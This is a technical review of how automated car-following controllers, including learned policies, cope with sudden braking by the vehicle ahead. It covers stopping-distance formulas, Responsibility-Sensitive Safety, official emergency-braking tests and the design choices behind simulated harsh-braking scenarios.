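# Sudden harsh braking by the vehicle ahead: how learned driving policies cope, and how risk-awareness is tested in simulation

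## Following distance, stopping distance and the kinds of controller compared

In car-following, a vehicle adjusts its speed to the one ahead in the same lane. This becomes dangerous when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, at close to the limit of its tyres' grip. The driver behind generally has a legal duty to be ready for this. The German road traffic regulation, as translated in *SanDRA* (2025), which uses it to check an automated vehicle's decisions, requires a distance large enough that "one can stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly". Whether an automated car meets that requirement depends on simple mechanics and on the kind of controller that drives it.

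The *ego vehicle* is driven by the controller under test, and the *lead vehicle* is directly ahead of it in the same lane. The *gap* is the distance from the lead vehicle's rear bumper to the ego vehicle's front bumper. Some authors measure from front bumper to front bumper instead, which adds the length of the lead vehicle. If that vehicle is 4.5 m long, a spacing of 17 m in one paper is the same as a gap of 12.5 m in another.

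The *time headway*, in seconds, is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Rules on following distance often amount to a minimum headway. According to *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* (Dikilitaş and Sayar, 2026), drivers in Türkiye commonly apply the rule that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h, which gives a headway of 1.8 s when both vehicles travel at the same speed. UN Regulation R157, on automated lane-keeping systems, sets the minimum at 1.6 s above 60 km/h, according to *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024).

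*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the ego vehicle's speed minus the lead vehicle's. It gives the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. When the speeds are equal, the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, regard this as a serious defect because the measure indicates no risk when a car follows another very closely at the same high speed, although a small change of speed by either vehicle could leave the following car almost no time to respond. Dikilitaş and Sayar credit Vogel with distinguishing a short headway, which marks a situation that could become dangerous, from a short time to collision, which marks a conflict already under way.

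*Response time* is the delay between the start of the lead vehicle's braking and the start of the ego vehicle's. For an automated car it covers sensing and computation, plus a communication delay if the lead vehicle signals its braking by radio.

### The controllers

A *rule-based controller* computes the car's speed or acceleration from a formula or set of rules written by an engineer. One of the simplest is Newell's car-following model, in which the car travels at the speed limit or at the speed that preserves a set time gap, whichever is lower. The basic model always keeps its minimum spacing, but it allows unlimited deceleration, which no real car can achieve. Jin (2025) found in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* that a version with a realistic limit could come too close to a stationary vehicle after approaching it at high speed. The advantage of rule-based controllers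 is that an engineer can read the intended following distance from the formula and check it.

*Reinforcement learning* produces a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. The designer specifies a reward, a number that might be positive for progress and heavily negative for a crash. Training then adjusts the policy, the mapping from what the car observes to what it does, to raise the total reward over time. Many methods use a Q-function, which rates how good each action is in the long run in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest rating. The following distance results from the balance between the reward for progress and the penalty for crashing, and from how often the lead vehicle braked hard during training, so nobody has to specify it.

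*Imitation learning* uses recordings of driving, often by people, instead of a reward. It trains the policy to do roughly what the driver did in each recorded situation, so the policy also learns human drivers' headways and response times. Its only examples of emergency braking are those in the recordings.

A *risk-aware policy* is a learned policy that uses an explicit estimate of danger as an input, in its reward, as a constraint on its actions or in its training objective. The estimate can be as simple as the time to collision, or the shortfall between the actual gap and a safe one. The choice matters for sudden braking because a shortfall in the gap can be detected before either car brakes, whereas the time to collision gives no warning while the two cars travel at the same speed. On its own, the time to collision therefore gives a policy no direct reason to drop back beforehand, though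 a policy trained to look far enough ahead may still learn to.

### The gap needed to stop in time

Suppose that both cars travel at speed $v$. The lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at a constant deceleration $d_L$. The ego vehicle continues at $v$ for a response time $\tau$ and then brakes at a constant $d_E$. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at deceleration $d$ travels $v^2/2d$ before it stops, so the ego vehicle needs $v\tau + v^2/2d_E$ in all. It has at its disposal the original gap and the road that the lead vehicle covered while stopping. The gap that just avoids contact is therefore

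$$g = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2d_E} - \frac{v^2}{2d_L}.$$

If both cars brake equally hard, the two braking distances cancel and only $v\tau$ remains, so the headway has to be at least as long as the response time at any speed. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* similarly describes headway as the time that the following driver has to reach the lead vehicle's deceleration. Alms and colleagues give a similar condition for the default driver model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with a single deceleration for both vehicles. This simplifies the condition but leaves out the extra distance that a follower with weaker brakes needs.

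If both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², figures that Ioannou and Monteiro also use in an example, the lead vehicle stops after 39.1 m, in just over three seconds. With a response time of 0.5 s, the ego vehicle covers 12.5 m before its brakes come on. If it can also brake at 8 m/s², the gap needed is 12.5 m. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², its braking distance rises to 52.1 m and the gap needed is about 25.5 m. Each further half second of delay adds 12.5 m to the gap.

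| Response time | Ego vehicle's deceleration | Gap needed | As time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12.5 m | 0.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 25.5 m | 1.0 s |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 1.0 s |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 38.0 m | 1.5 s |

At this speed, reducing braking deceleration by 2 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance about as much as braking half a second later. R157's 1.6 s headway is 40 m, which would give a car with the weaker brakes about 1.1 s to start braking.

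Two cars on the same road could plausibly differ by 2 m/s² in how hard they can brake. The friction between tyre and road limits the braking force, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many things that can reduce a particular car's braking, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tread, high tyre pressure and damaged actuators. Braking is also less effective downhill and in bends, where the tyres must use part of their grip to turn the car. The ego vehicle may lack a precise estimate of its own braking ability, and it has even less information about the lead vehicle's.

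Brakes also take time to reach full force. Ioannou and Monteiro include this build-up in their calculation, and their formula implies that it adds nearly as much distance as an extra delay half as long. Brakes whose force builds up steadily from zero over 0.4 s would add about 5 m to the figures in the table.

Now suppose that the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, but starts with a gap of only 20 m. From its front bumper to the point where the lead vehicle's rear bumper comes to rest is 59.1 m. The response time uses up 12.5 m, which leaves 46.6 m for braking, 5.5 m too little. The speed at impact is

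$$\sqrt{25^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 46.6} \approx 8 \text{ m/s},$$

or a little under 30 km/h, into a car that has already stopped.

The usual warning measures give little sign of this early on. Half a second after the lead vehicle starts to brake, the gap has shrunk by one metre and the closing speed is 4 m/s. The time to collision is then 4.75 s, longer than either of the thresholds (3 s and 4 s) that Dikilitaş and Sayar tried for flagging a dangerous follower. Another common measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is about 0.4 m/s² here. Yet braking at 6 m/s² from that moment on will not prevent the collision. Both measures are calculated as if the lead vehicle will keep its present speed, but it is braking to a stop.

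Ioannou and Monteiro propose a measure that does account for future braking. They define risk as the severity of the collision that would follow if the lead vehicle began emergency braking now, measured by the difference in speed between the vehicles at impact. A gap that is safe in this worst case has zero risk, and the 20 m gap above has a risk of about 8 m/s.

A car that follows far too closely can score better on impact speed than one that nearly keeps a safe distance, because impact speed does not fall steadily as the gap grows. With a gap of 5 m, and everything else in the example unchanged, the ego vehicle hits the lead vehicle after about 1.3 s. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to about 20 m/s and the lead vehicle to about 14 m/s, so the impact speed, which is the difference between them, is under 6 m/s. Impact speed is highest with a gap of around 18 m, where it exceeds 9 m/s.

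### When the closest point comes before the stop

The formula for $g$ compares where the two cars stop. This is enough if both start at the same speed and the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the lead vehicle. The ego vehicle is then never the slower of the two, so the gap never widens and is smallest once both have stopped.

If the ego vehicle has better brakes than the lead vehicle, the gap between them may be smallest before the vehicles stop. The ego vehicle closes in during its response time, then slows faster than the lead vehicle, and the gap starts to widen once their speeds are equal. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a calculation based on stopping positions can miss a crash in this case, because the calculation allows the ego vehicle to pass through the lead vehicle and still end up behind it.

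Reversing the roles in the example shows the size of the error. Let the lead vehicle brake at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 8 m/s², again from 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s. Comparing final positions gives a required gap of minus 0.5 m, as if the cars could start bumper to bumper. In fact the ego vehicle gains 0.75 m on the lead vehicle during the response time and is then 3 m/s faster. Its advantage in braking is 2 m/s², so it needs another 1.5 s to match speeds, and it gains a further 2.25 m in that time. The true requirement is 3 m. For equal starting speeds the general expression is

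$$g = \frac{d_E\, d_L\, \tau^2}{2\,(d_E - d_L)},$$

to which Ioannou and Monteiro's formula reduces if the brakes act at once and the ego vehicle holds its speed during the response time. The starting speed has dropped out altogether.

Jin worked out exactly when this second expression applies. Two cars that start at the same speed are closest partway through braking only if the ego vehicle both brakes harder and stops before the lead vehicle does. If the lead vehicle in the example brakes at 7.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle brakes harder but still stops about 0.3 s later because of its delay. The vehicles are therefore closest once both have stopped, and the gap needed is 9.9 m.

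### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal version of this reasoning is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They wanted a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care that an engineer could verify for a given car. For two vehicles driving in the same direction it requires a gap of at least

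$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles and $\rho$ is the response time. The front vehicle brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$, and the rear vehicle, once it responds, brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. RSS adds $a_{\text{accel}}$ because the rear vehicle may be accelerating when the front one starts to brake, and may keep accelerating throughout the response time.

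In the running example, with the ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s², accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay raises the required gap from about 25.5 m to about 30 m. Only 0.25 m of the increase is extra distance travelled during the delay. The rest is extra braking distance, because the ego vehicle now starts braking from 26 m/s and braking distance grows with the square of speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can compare stopping positions because their proof assumes that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. Koopman and colleagues added a term for the moment when the speeds are equal, to cover a rear vehicle with better brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, includes a proof that, within the assumptions of RSS, any following distance shorter than the required one allows a collision in the worst case.

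The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the values used in the formula, and it no longer holds if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. Setting $b_{\max}$ very high avoids that but makes the car drive extremely cautiously. As $b_{\max}$ approaches infinity, the formula treats every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the gap in the example becomes 69 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Koopman and colleagues similarly object to a single worst-case figure for all conditions, because few people would accept a distance that is safe on an icy hill when they are driving on flat, dry tarmac.

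RSS also prescribes how the rear vehicle must respond when the gap falls below $d_{\min}$. It must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. RSS can therefore be used both as a measure of distance and as a safeguard that takes over from another controller, the arrangement in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023).

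### A longer gap or a faster reaction

A controller can therefore avoid the crash either by keeping a longer gap beforehand or by braking sooner and harder once the lead vehicle brakes. One controller might follow at 40 m, take one second to respond and brake at 6 m/s², while another might follow at 15 m, respond in half a second and brake at 8 m/s². In the example, both would stop with about 2 m to spare, so a test that counts only collisions would score them the same.

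The two controllers do not handle emergencies equally well. If another car cuts in and leaves each of them 20 m behind a vehicle at the same speed, which then brakes at 8 m/s², the slower controller hits it at a speed difference of about 11 m/s, while the quicker one stops with 7.5 m to spare. However, the quicker controller's usual 15 m gap is only enough if its brakes perform as expected. If wet brakes cut its deceleration to 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 25.5 m and will hit the lead vehicle. The longer gap has a drawback too, since very defensive driving holds up other traffic.

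If the experimenter fixes the gap and the speeds at the moment the lead vehicle brakes, the controllers can differ only in how they react. If each controller has been driving freely beforehand, a lower collision count may only reflect a longer following distance, which an engineer could get from a rule-based controller by changing one parameter. To distinguish this from a better reaction, researchers need to report the gap or headway when braking begins, the response time and the deceleration the ego vehicle reached, along with the collisions.

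## Why sudden braking by the vehicle ahead is a standard test

Rear-end collisions are among the most common road crashes, and many begin with the vehicle in front slowing down. A 2007 typology from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorted police-reported crashes from 2004 by what happened just before impact. Among crashes involving a car or other light vehicle, the lead vehicle was decelerating in about 7%, had already stopped in about 16%, and was moving at a steady lower speed in 3 to 4%. Roughly a quarter of these rear-end crashes therefore began with a decelerating lead vehicle. The true share may be higher, since a vehicle that braked to a halt moments before it was hit can count as stopped. These figures are more than twenty years old and do not show how hard the lead vehicle braked.

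NHTSA (2024), in defending its rule on automatic emergency braking, noted that low-speed rear-end collisions cause fewer severe injuries than high-speed ones.

### The official tests

Three official texts specify a test in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Two cover automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a human driver has not. One of these is from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe and awards points for the feature. The other is a US standard that will make it compulsory. The third, a United Nations regulation, covers systems that drive the vehicle themselves.

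In Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car under test follows a dummy car at the same speed with a time headway of 1.0 s. The dummy then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 4 m/s² within a second. Test speeds run from 30 to 130 km/h in steps of 10, and in some runs the two cars only partly overlap. The score depends on the difference in speed at impact. Avoiding contact earns full marks, and a mild enough impact earns partial marks. In the protocol's worked example for a test at 60 km/h, the car scores nothing only if it hits at more than 30 km/h.

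The manufacturer predicts the result for each combination of speed and overlap, and the test laboratory checks a few at random. The laboratory may also vary the set-up, for instance by having the dummy brake at 6 m/s² or cutting the headway to 0.5 s. In these harder variants, the car only has to avoid the worst scoring band.

The US test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually called FMVSS 127. Both vehicles travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart. The lead vehicle brakes to a stop at 0.3 to 0.5 g (2.9 to 4.9 m/s²), and the car behind must stop without touching it. In some runs the automatic system does all the braking. In others the tester also applies the brake pedal one second after the collision warning, hard enough to produce 0.4 g without the system's help.

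*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods at up to 130 km/h. It requires the system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too small a gap. The track test must cover the system's whole speed range, on straight and curved road, with the lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or more until it stops.

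| Test | Speed of both vehicles | Gap when braking starts | Lead vehicle's deceleration | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | 30–130 km/h | 1.0 s headway (8.3–36.1 m) | 4 m/s² | Points according to impact speed, full marks for no contact |
| FMVSS 127 | 50 or 80 km/h | 12–40 m | 2.9–4.9 m/s² | No contact |
| Regulation 157 | Whole operating range, up to 130 km/h | Chosen by the system, subject to a minimum | At least 6 m/s² | No contact |

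The first two tests fix the gap and so measure only the reaction, whereas Regulation 157 lets the system set the following distance, subject to a minimum. For cars and vans, the minimum rises from 2 m at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 m at 60 km/h, a headway of 1.6 s. Buses and lorries must leave 40 m at 60 km/h. Alms and colleagues gave 1.6 s as the minimum above 60 km/h, but the table in the 2023 text stops at 60 km/h, and national rules on following distance apply at higher speeds.

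### How hard the lead vehicle brakes in the tests

Ignoring slopes and aerodynamic forces, a car can decelerate no faster than the road's friction coefficient multiplied by gravity. Euro NCAP requires a dry track with a coefficient of at least 0.9, which allows about 8.8 m/s². The Code of Federal Regulations specifies 1.02, which allows about 10 m/s². In both emergency-braking tests, the lead vehicle brakes at less than half the limit. Regulation 157's minimum of 6 m/s² is about two-thirds of the Euro NCAP track's limit.

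This greatly affects how much time the ego vehicle has to respond. Rearranging the formulas for the required gap gives the longest response time that still avoids contact. The table below assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and that both vehicles' brakes act instantly. The last column shows the result if the lead vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s².

| Test case | Response time allowed in the test | Response time allowed if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² |
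|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, 30 km/h, 8.3 m gap, 4 m/s² | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Euro NCAP, 130 km/h, 36.1 m gap, 4 m/s² | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| FMVSS 127, 80 km/h, 12 m gap, 4.9 m/s² | 1.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Regulation 157, 60 km/h, 26.7 m gap, 6 m/s² | 1.9 s | 1.6 s |

At 130 km/h, a car has three times as long to respond in the Euro NCAP test as it would if the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s². Both tests allow slightly more time in practice, because the lead vehicle takes up to 1.0 s (Euro NCAP) or 1.5 s (FMVSS 127) to reach its full deceleration. A car could pass either test and still hit a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as its tyres allow, even with the same initial gap.

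The official tests are still not easy for production cars, whose systems must detect the braking with enough confidence to act. NHTSA reported that in its 2023 research, one car avoided contact in every trial at 80 km/h with a 12 m gap, while another did so in two of five. One car's only contacts in the lead-vehicle and pedestrian tests came in three of the five runs with a braking lead vehicle, which it struck at about 5 km/h or less. Only a few cars took part, and their makers had not designed them to meet the standard.

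### Where the US standard stands

FMVSS 127 is due to apply to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Carmakers have opposed its ban on any contact. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to permit low-speed impacts, such as those up to 10 km/h. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, wanted lower test speeds and different gaps. NHTSA refused these requests in November 2024.

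The main safety objection was that a car whose system was tuned to avoid every collision in the tests would sometimes brake needlessly and be hit from behind. Toyota argued that higher test speeds force the system to brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver in front intends to do. NHTSA replied that the companies had given no evidence that false alarms would become more frequent. It had no figures of its own either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate would match that of current cars. The disagreement is therefore still open, and it applies to any controller that brakes at an early sign of danger.

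The rule may still change. A court has suspended the legal challenge to it, and in March 2026 the US Department of Transportation said it was preparing an amendment. As of 6 August 2026, the text in the Code of Federal Regulations had not changed since December 2024 and still contained the 2029 deadline, the 12–40 m gaps and the no-contact requirement.

### Preventable and unpreventable collisions

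No controller can avoid every collision, because another car may cut in so closely that even immediate full braking would not prevent a crash. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system not to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, an authority can simulate a "competent and careful" human driver in the same situation. The automated system should avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids. Collisions that the simulated driver fails to avoid count as unpreventable, although the United Nations expects automated systems to avoid some of those as well.

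The regulation gives two driver models as guidance. The first uses fixed delays. When the lead vehicle's deceleration passes 5 m/s², the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In the second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it.

Braking in the first model takes time to build up, which adds about as much distance as an extra 0.3 s of delay, so the model's effective response time is 1.45 s. In the running example, with both cars at 90 km/h and the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², this driver needs a gap of about 38 m, a headway of 1.5 s. According to the regulation, the driver can avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at up to 1.0 g from a headway of 2.0 s. This is consistent with the stopping-distance formula, which gives a required headway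 of 1.7 s at 60 km/h and just under 2.0 s at 130 km/h.

These figures also show that the automated system must perform slightly better than the regulation's reference driver. At 60 km/h the system may follow as close as 26.7 m, but the simulated driver needs about 28 m to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at 1.0 g. From 26.7 m, the driver would hit the stopped car at about 17 km/h. The system must avoid a collision from that gap even when the lead vehicle brakes at full force, so with the same brakes it has to react about 0.1 s sooner than the driver.

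Taken literally, the 5 m/s² threshold means the first model would never react to a lead vehicle braking steadily at 4 m/s², as in the standard Euro NCAP test, or at the 4.9 m/s² maximum in FMVSS 127. The model can serve as a yardstick for harsh braking, but it is not useful for judging whether a driver would have avoided a collision after moderate braking.

A more general problem is that the verdict depends on the starting state, including the following distance. In the running example, a controller that follows at 15 m might hit the lead vehicle. The reference driver would also crash from that distance, so the collision would count as unpreventable even though the controller set the gap. Regulation 157 guards against this with a separate rule on minimum gaps. A simulation study that uses the reference driver without that rule would count collisions caused by tailgating as unpreventable.

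Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on the reference driver. A car that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 12.5 m in this example, so the same collision would count as avoidable if that car were the reference. A count of avoidable collisions therefore means little unless the study states the reference driver's delay and braking, and when that driver takes over.

### How realistic the reference drivers are

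The models have had little testing against real emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The events came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. The researchers reconstructed each event and replaced the human driver's evasive action with each model's braking.

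The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of those, with a median difference of 0.5 s across all 34, and crashed three times where the human had not. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, with a median difference of 0.7 s across all 38. It sometimes reacted to small sideways movements well before the other car changed lanes.

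The crash count is weaker evidence than the late braking. All 38 events were selected as near-crashes, so none of the human drivers had crashed, and a model could only match that record or do worse. The drivers in the sample were not chosen for being careful, and two-thirds were under 35, so a model of a competent and careful driver should react at least as early as they did.

Only part of this criticism applies to a braking lead vehicle. In a cut-in, the fixed-delay model does not respond until the other car has moved a set distance from the centre of its lane, and it brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s. Its rules for a lead vehicle already in the lane include neither condition. But the criticism of the fixed delay still applies. Olleja and colleagues point out that human response times in rear-end conflicts vary with urgency, whereas the model always takes 1.15 s to start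 braking.

If the reference driver reacts too slowly, an automated car can pass the test while failing to avoid collisions that a good human driver would have avoided. If the reference driver brakes at the first sign of danger, it may avoid collisions that no human could, making the standard stricter than its stated aim. The reference driver's reaction speed also matters when researchers use one of these models as the rule-based baseline for a learned policy, since a slow driver is easier to outperform.

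### Why the case suits learned policies

Sudden braking by the vehicle ahead is easy to specify. On a straight, level road, the essentials are the two speeds, the gap, the lead vehicle's deceleration and how quickly that deceleration builds up. The United Nations lists all of these among the scenario's parameters. Different research groups can therefore run the same test, or change a single number to see where a policy begins to fail. Scenarios with pedestrians, junctions or merging traffic need many more assumptions about what other people will do.

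Stopping-distance formulas also give the limits in advance. For any starting state and assumed braking ability, they show whether a collision is physically avoidable and how quickly the car must respond. This is particularly useful with a learned policy, whose following distance nobody has specified. If the policy crashes from a gap that allowed 1.4 s to respond, its response was too slow or too weak. If the gap allowed no time, the fault lay earlier, in the following distance or in whatever brought the two cars so close.

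The third reason is that emergencies are rare in ordinary driving data. In earlier work that Olleja and colleagues followed up, researchers searched the SHRP2 recordings of more than 3,000 drivers for critical cut-ins and found 685, only three of which were crashes. A search for hard braking by lead vehicles would give a different number, but everyday recordings probably contain very few examples of either for a policy to learn from. Olleja and colleagues add that testing a model in everyday driving shows only how it behaves in everyday driving.

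Adding recorded near-crashes to the training data would only partly help. SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by searching for signs such as sudden braking by the recorded driver, so the search would usually have missed a driver who had left a long gap and slowed gently when the car in front braked. A policy that imitated the collected events would learn emergency braking mostly from drivers who had put themselves in a position where they needed it.

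## How harsh-braking scenarios are built in simulation

Recorded driving contains few emergencies, but experimenters can create as many as they want in simulation. They have to choose every detail, and a seemingly minor choice can determine whether a crash is avoidable.

### One scenario, setting by setting

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance* (Chen, Gong and Yang, 2024) simulates three vehicles travelling in one lane at 90 km/h, 16 m apart, with the ego vehicle in the middle. Between 1 and 1.5 s after the start, the lead vehicle brakes at about 3 m/s². Chen and colleagues call this emergency braking, although a car on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard. An ego vehicle that brakes at 7.5 m/s², their figure for light vehicles, could wait 2.5 s before responding and still avoid the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s²,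 the ego vehicle would have to respond within about 0.5 s.

The trigger is the condition that starts the braking. Chen and colleagues use elapsed time. A tutorial for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, uses distance thresholds, and CARLA's scenario software also offers triggers based on headway, time to collision or acceleration. If the lead vehicle brakes within a second or two of the start, the scenario in effect fixes the gap, because the policy has little time to change it. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021), the lead vehicle brakes hard about once an hour, which gives the policy time to set its own gap. With a headway trigger that requires the ego vehicle to be within 1 s of the lead vehicle, a cautious controller may never set off the braking, and the experimenter must decide whether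 to count that run as a success.

The next settings are how sharply the lead vehicle brakes, for how long, and on what surface. In the running example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s. The table shows how changing one setting affects the gap needed to avoid contact.

| Change to the running example | Gap needed |
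|---|---|
| None | 25.5 m |
| The lead vehicle's braking builds up steadily over 1 s | 13.4 m |
| The lead vehicle brakes for 1 s, then holds its speed | 5.3 m |
| The lead vehicle brakes at 12 m/s² | 38.5 m |
| The lead vehicle stops instantly | 64.6 m |
| The ego vehicle responds after 0.01 s | 13.3 m |
| A slippery road limits both vehicles to 3.9 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| The same road limits only the ego vehicle | 53.1 m |

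The same controller, following at 30 m, would pass five of these eight tests and crash in the other three. Two of the three crashes require the lead vehicle to brake harder than a normal dry road allows. Such braking can occur in simulation when a script sets the lead vehicle's speed or deceleration directly instead of applying its brakes.

The third crash comes from applying the friction limit to only one car. Kuutti and colleagues drew a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0 for each run, and a harsh-braking deceleration for the lead vehicle between 3 and 6 m/s². A coefficient of 0.4 allows a deceleration of at most about 3.9 m/s². Unless the simulator applies the same limit to the lead vehicle, some combinations let it brake harder than the ego vehicle can on the same road.

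A simulator can easily leave out brake lag and perception delay by giving the controller exact positions and speeds at every step and carrying out its commands immediately. The response time is then about one time step, which is 0.04 s for Kuutti and colleagues and 0.125 s in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026). Both are far shorter than the half second in the running example. Chen and colleagues model sensing somewhat more realistically. Their ego vehicle measures only distances and its own position, and estimates the other vehicles' speeds and accelerations with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from imperfect measurements.

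Traffic in the next lane determines whether the ego vehicle has to brake. In one test in *SECRM-2D* (2024), the braking vehicle blocked only one lane, so the ego vehicle could avoid it by changing lanes, but in a second test it could not. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* includes a case in which the lead vehicle slows suddenly because of an obstacle. The ego vehicle may brake or steer around it, so avoiding a collision does not prove that the controller can stop in time.

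If a scenario includes a vehicle behind the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle can also be hit from behind, and the result depends on how the rear vehicle behaves. Suppose a scripted car follows 16 m behind the ego vehicle at a constant 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the scripted car hits it 2.3 s later at a speed difference of about 14 m/s. A human driver would probably have braked. A policy trained in such traffic could learn to brake too gently, because braking hard leads to collisions from behind. In the final tests by Chen and colleagues, the rear vehicle reacts only when its time to collision falls below 1.4 s.

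Finally, the run needs an end condition. In the running example, the ego vehicle is still travelling at 9 m/s when the lead vehicle stops, so ending the run then would miss some collisions. The basic car-following scenario in CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios* ends when the ego vehicle has stopped close enough behind the lead vehicle, or when time runs out. If the ego vehicle stops too far back, the run continues to the time limit, so a timeout does not necessarily mean the controller failed to brake.

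### What the simulators represent

| Simulator | What it represents | What it leaves out or simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Cars on a multi-lane road, moving by simple equations | Tyre forces, sensors |
| SUMO | Large volumes of traffic with rule-based drivers | Tyre forces, sensors, reaction times |
| CARLA | Vehicle physics, road friction, cameras, lidar and radar | The full variety and imperfection of real sensor data |
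| nuPlan and Waymax | Traffic from recorded drives, with road users as boxes | Simulated sensor data |
| UniSim | Sensor data regenerated from recorded drives | Exact physics, since a neural network generates the scene |

The simpler simulators run quickly, which matters when a policy needs millions of training steps. They are adequate for studying following distance, but they cannot show whether a camera-based system would notice the braking in time.

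SUMO's default handling of reaction time is a weakness for this test. Alms and colleagues explain that its drivers react at every simulation step, so their reaction time equals the length of a step. The usual workaround is to let drivers make decisions less often, and Alms and colleagues used an interval of 0.75 s. The delay then varies from almost zero, if the lead vehicle brakes just before a decision is due, to nearly 0.75 s, if it brakes just after one. At 25 m/s, the following vehicle travels almost 19 m in 0.75 s. The same controller could therefore stop safely in one run and crash in the next, depending on when the braking began.

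Simulators built from recorded drives have realistic traffic, but if the surrounding cars replay their recorded paths, the one behind will not respond when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the original driver did. Some simulators avoid this. According to *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026), nuPlan's simulated traffic is reactive, and UniSim lets researchers edit where other road users are.

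CARLA is the most common of these simulators for testing systems that drive from camera images. Its ready-made harsh-braking event is HardBreakRoute, in which all the vehicles in front of the ego vehicle brake hard, according to the release notes for CARLA's scenario software. The notes' description of the event gives no speed, gap or deceleration. The notes also list fixes for errors that could have affected test results. In one scenario the vehicles ahead moved faster than intended, and an older version of the software counted some long contacts as several collisions. A study using CARLA therefore needs to state the software version. It also needs to repeat its runs, since Khanzada and colleagues, who replayed CARLA routes with identical settings, did not assume that the replays matched exactly.

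### The "emergency brake" score in Bench2Drive

HardBreakRoute is also part of Bench2Drive, a widely used set of CARLA tests that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bench2Drive*. The set has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenarios. A route counts as a success if the car reaches its destination in time and breaks no traffic rules. Jia and colleagues group the scenarios into five skills, including "Emergency Brake".

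That skill covers twelve scenarios, and HardBreakRoute is the only one in which the vehicles ahead simply brake hard. The others include pedestrians stepping into the road, parked cars pulling out, vehicles running red lights, and loss of control on a bad surface. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) illustrates the skill with a car that brakes for a pedestrian while turning left.

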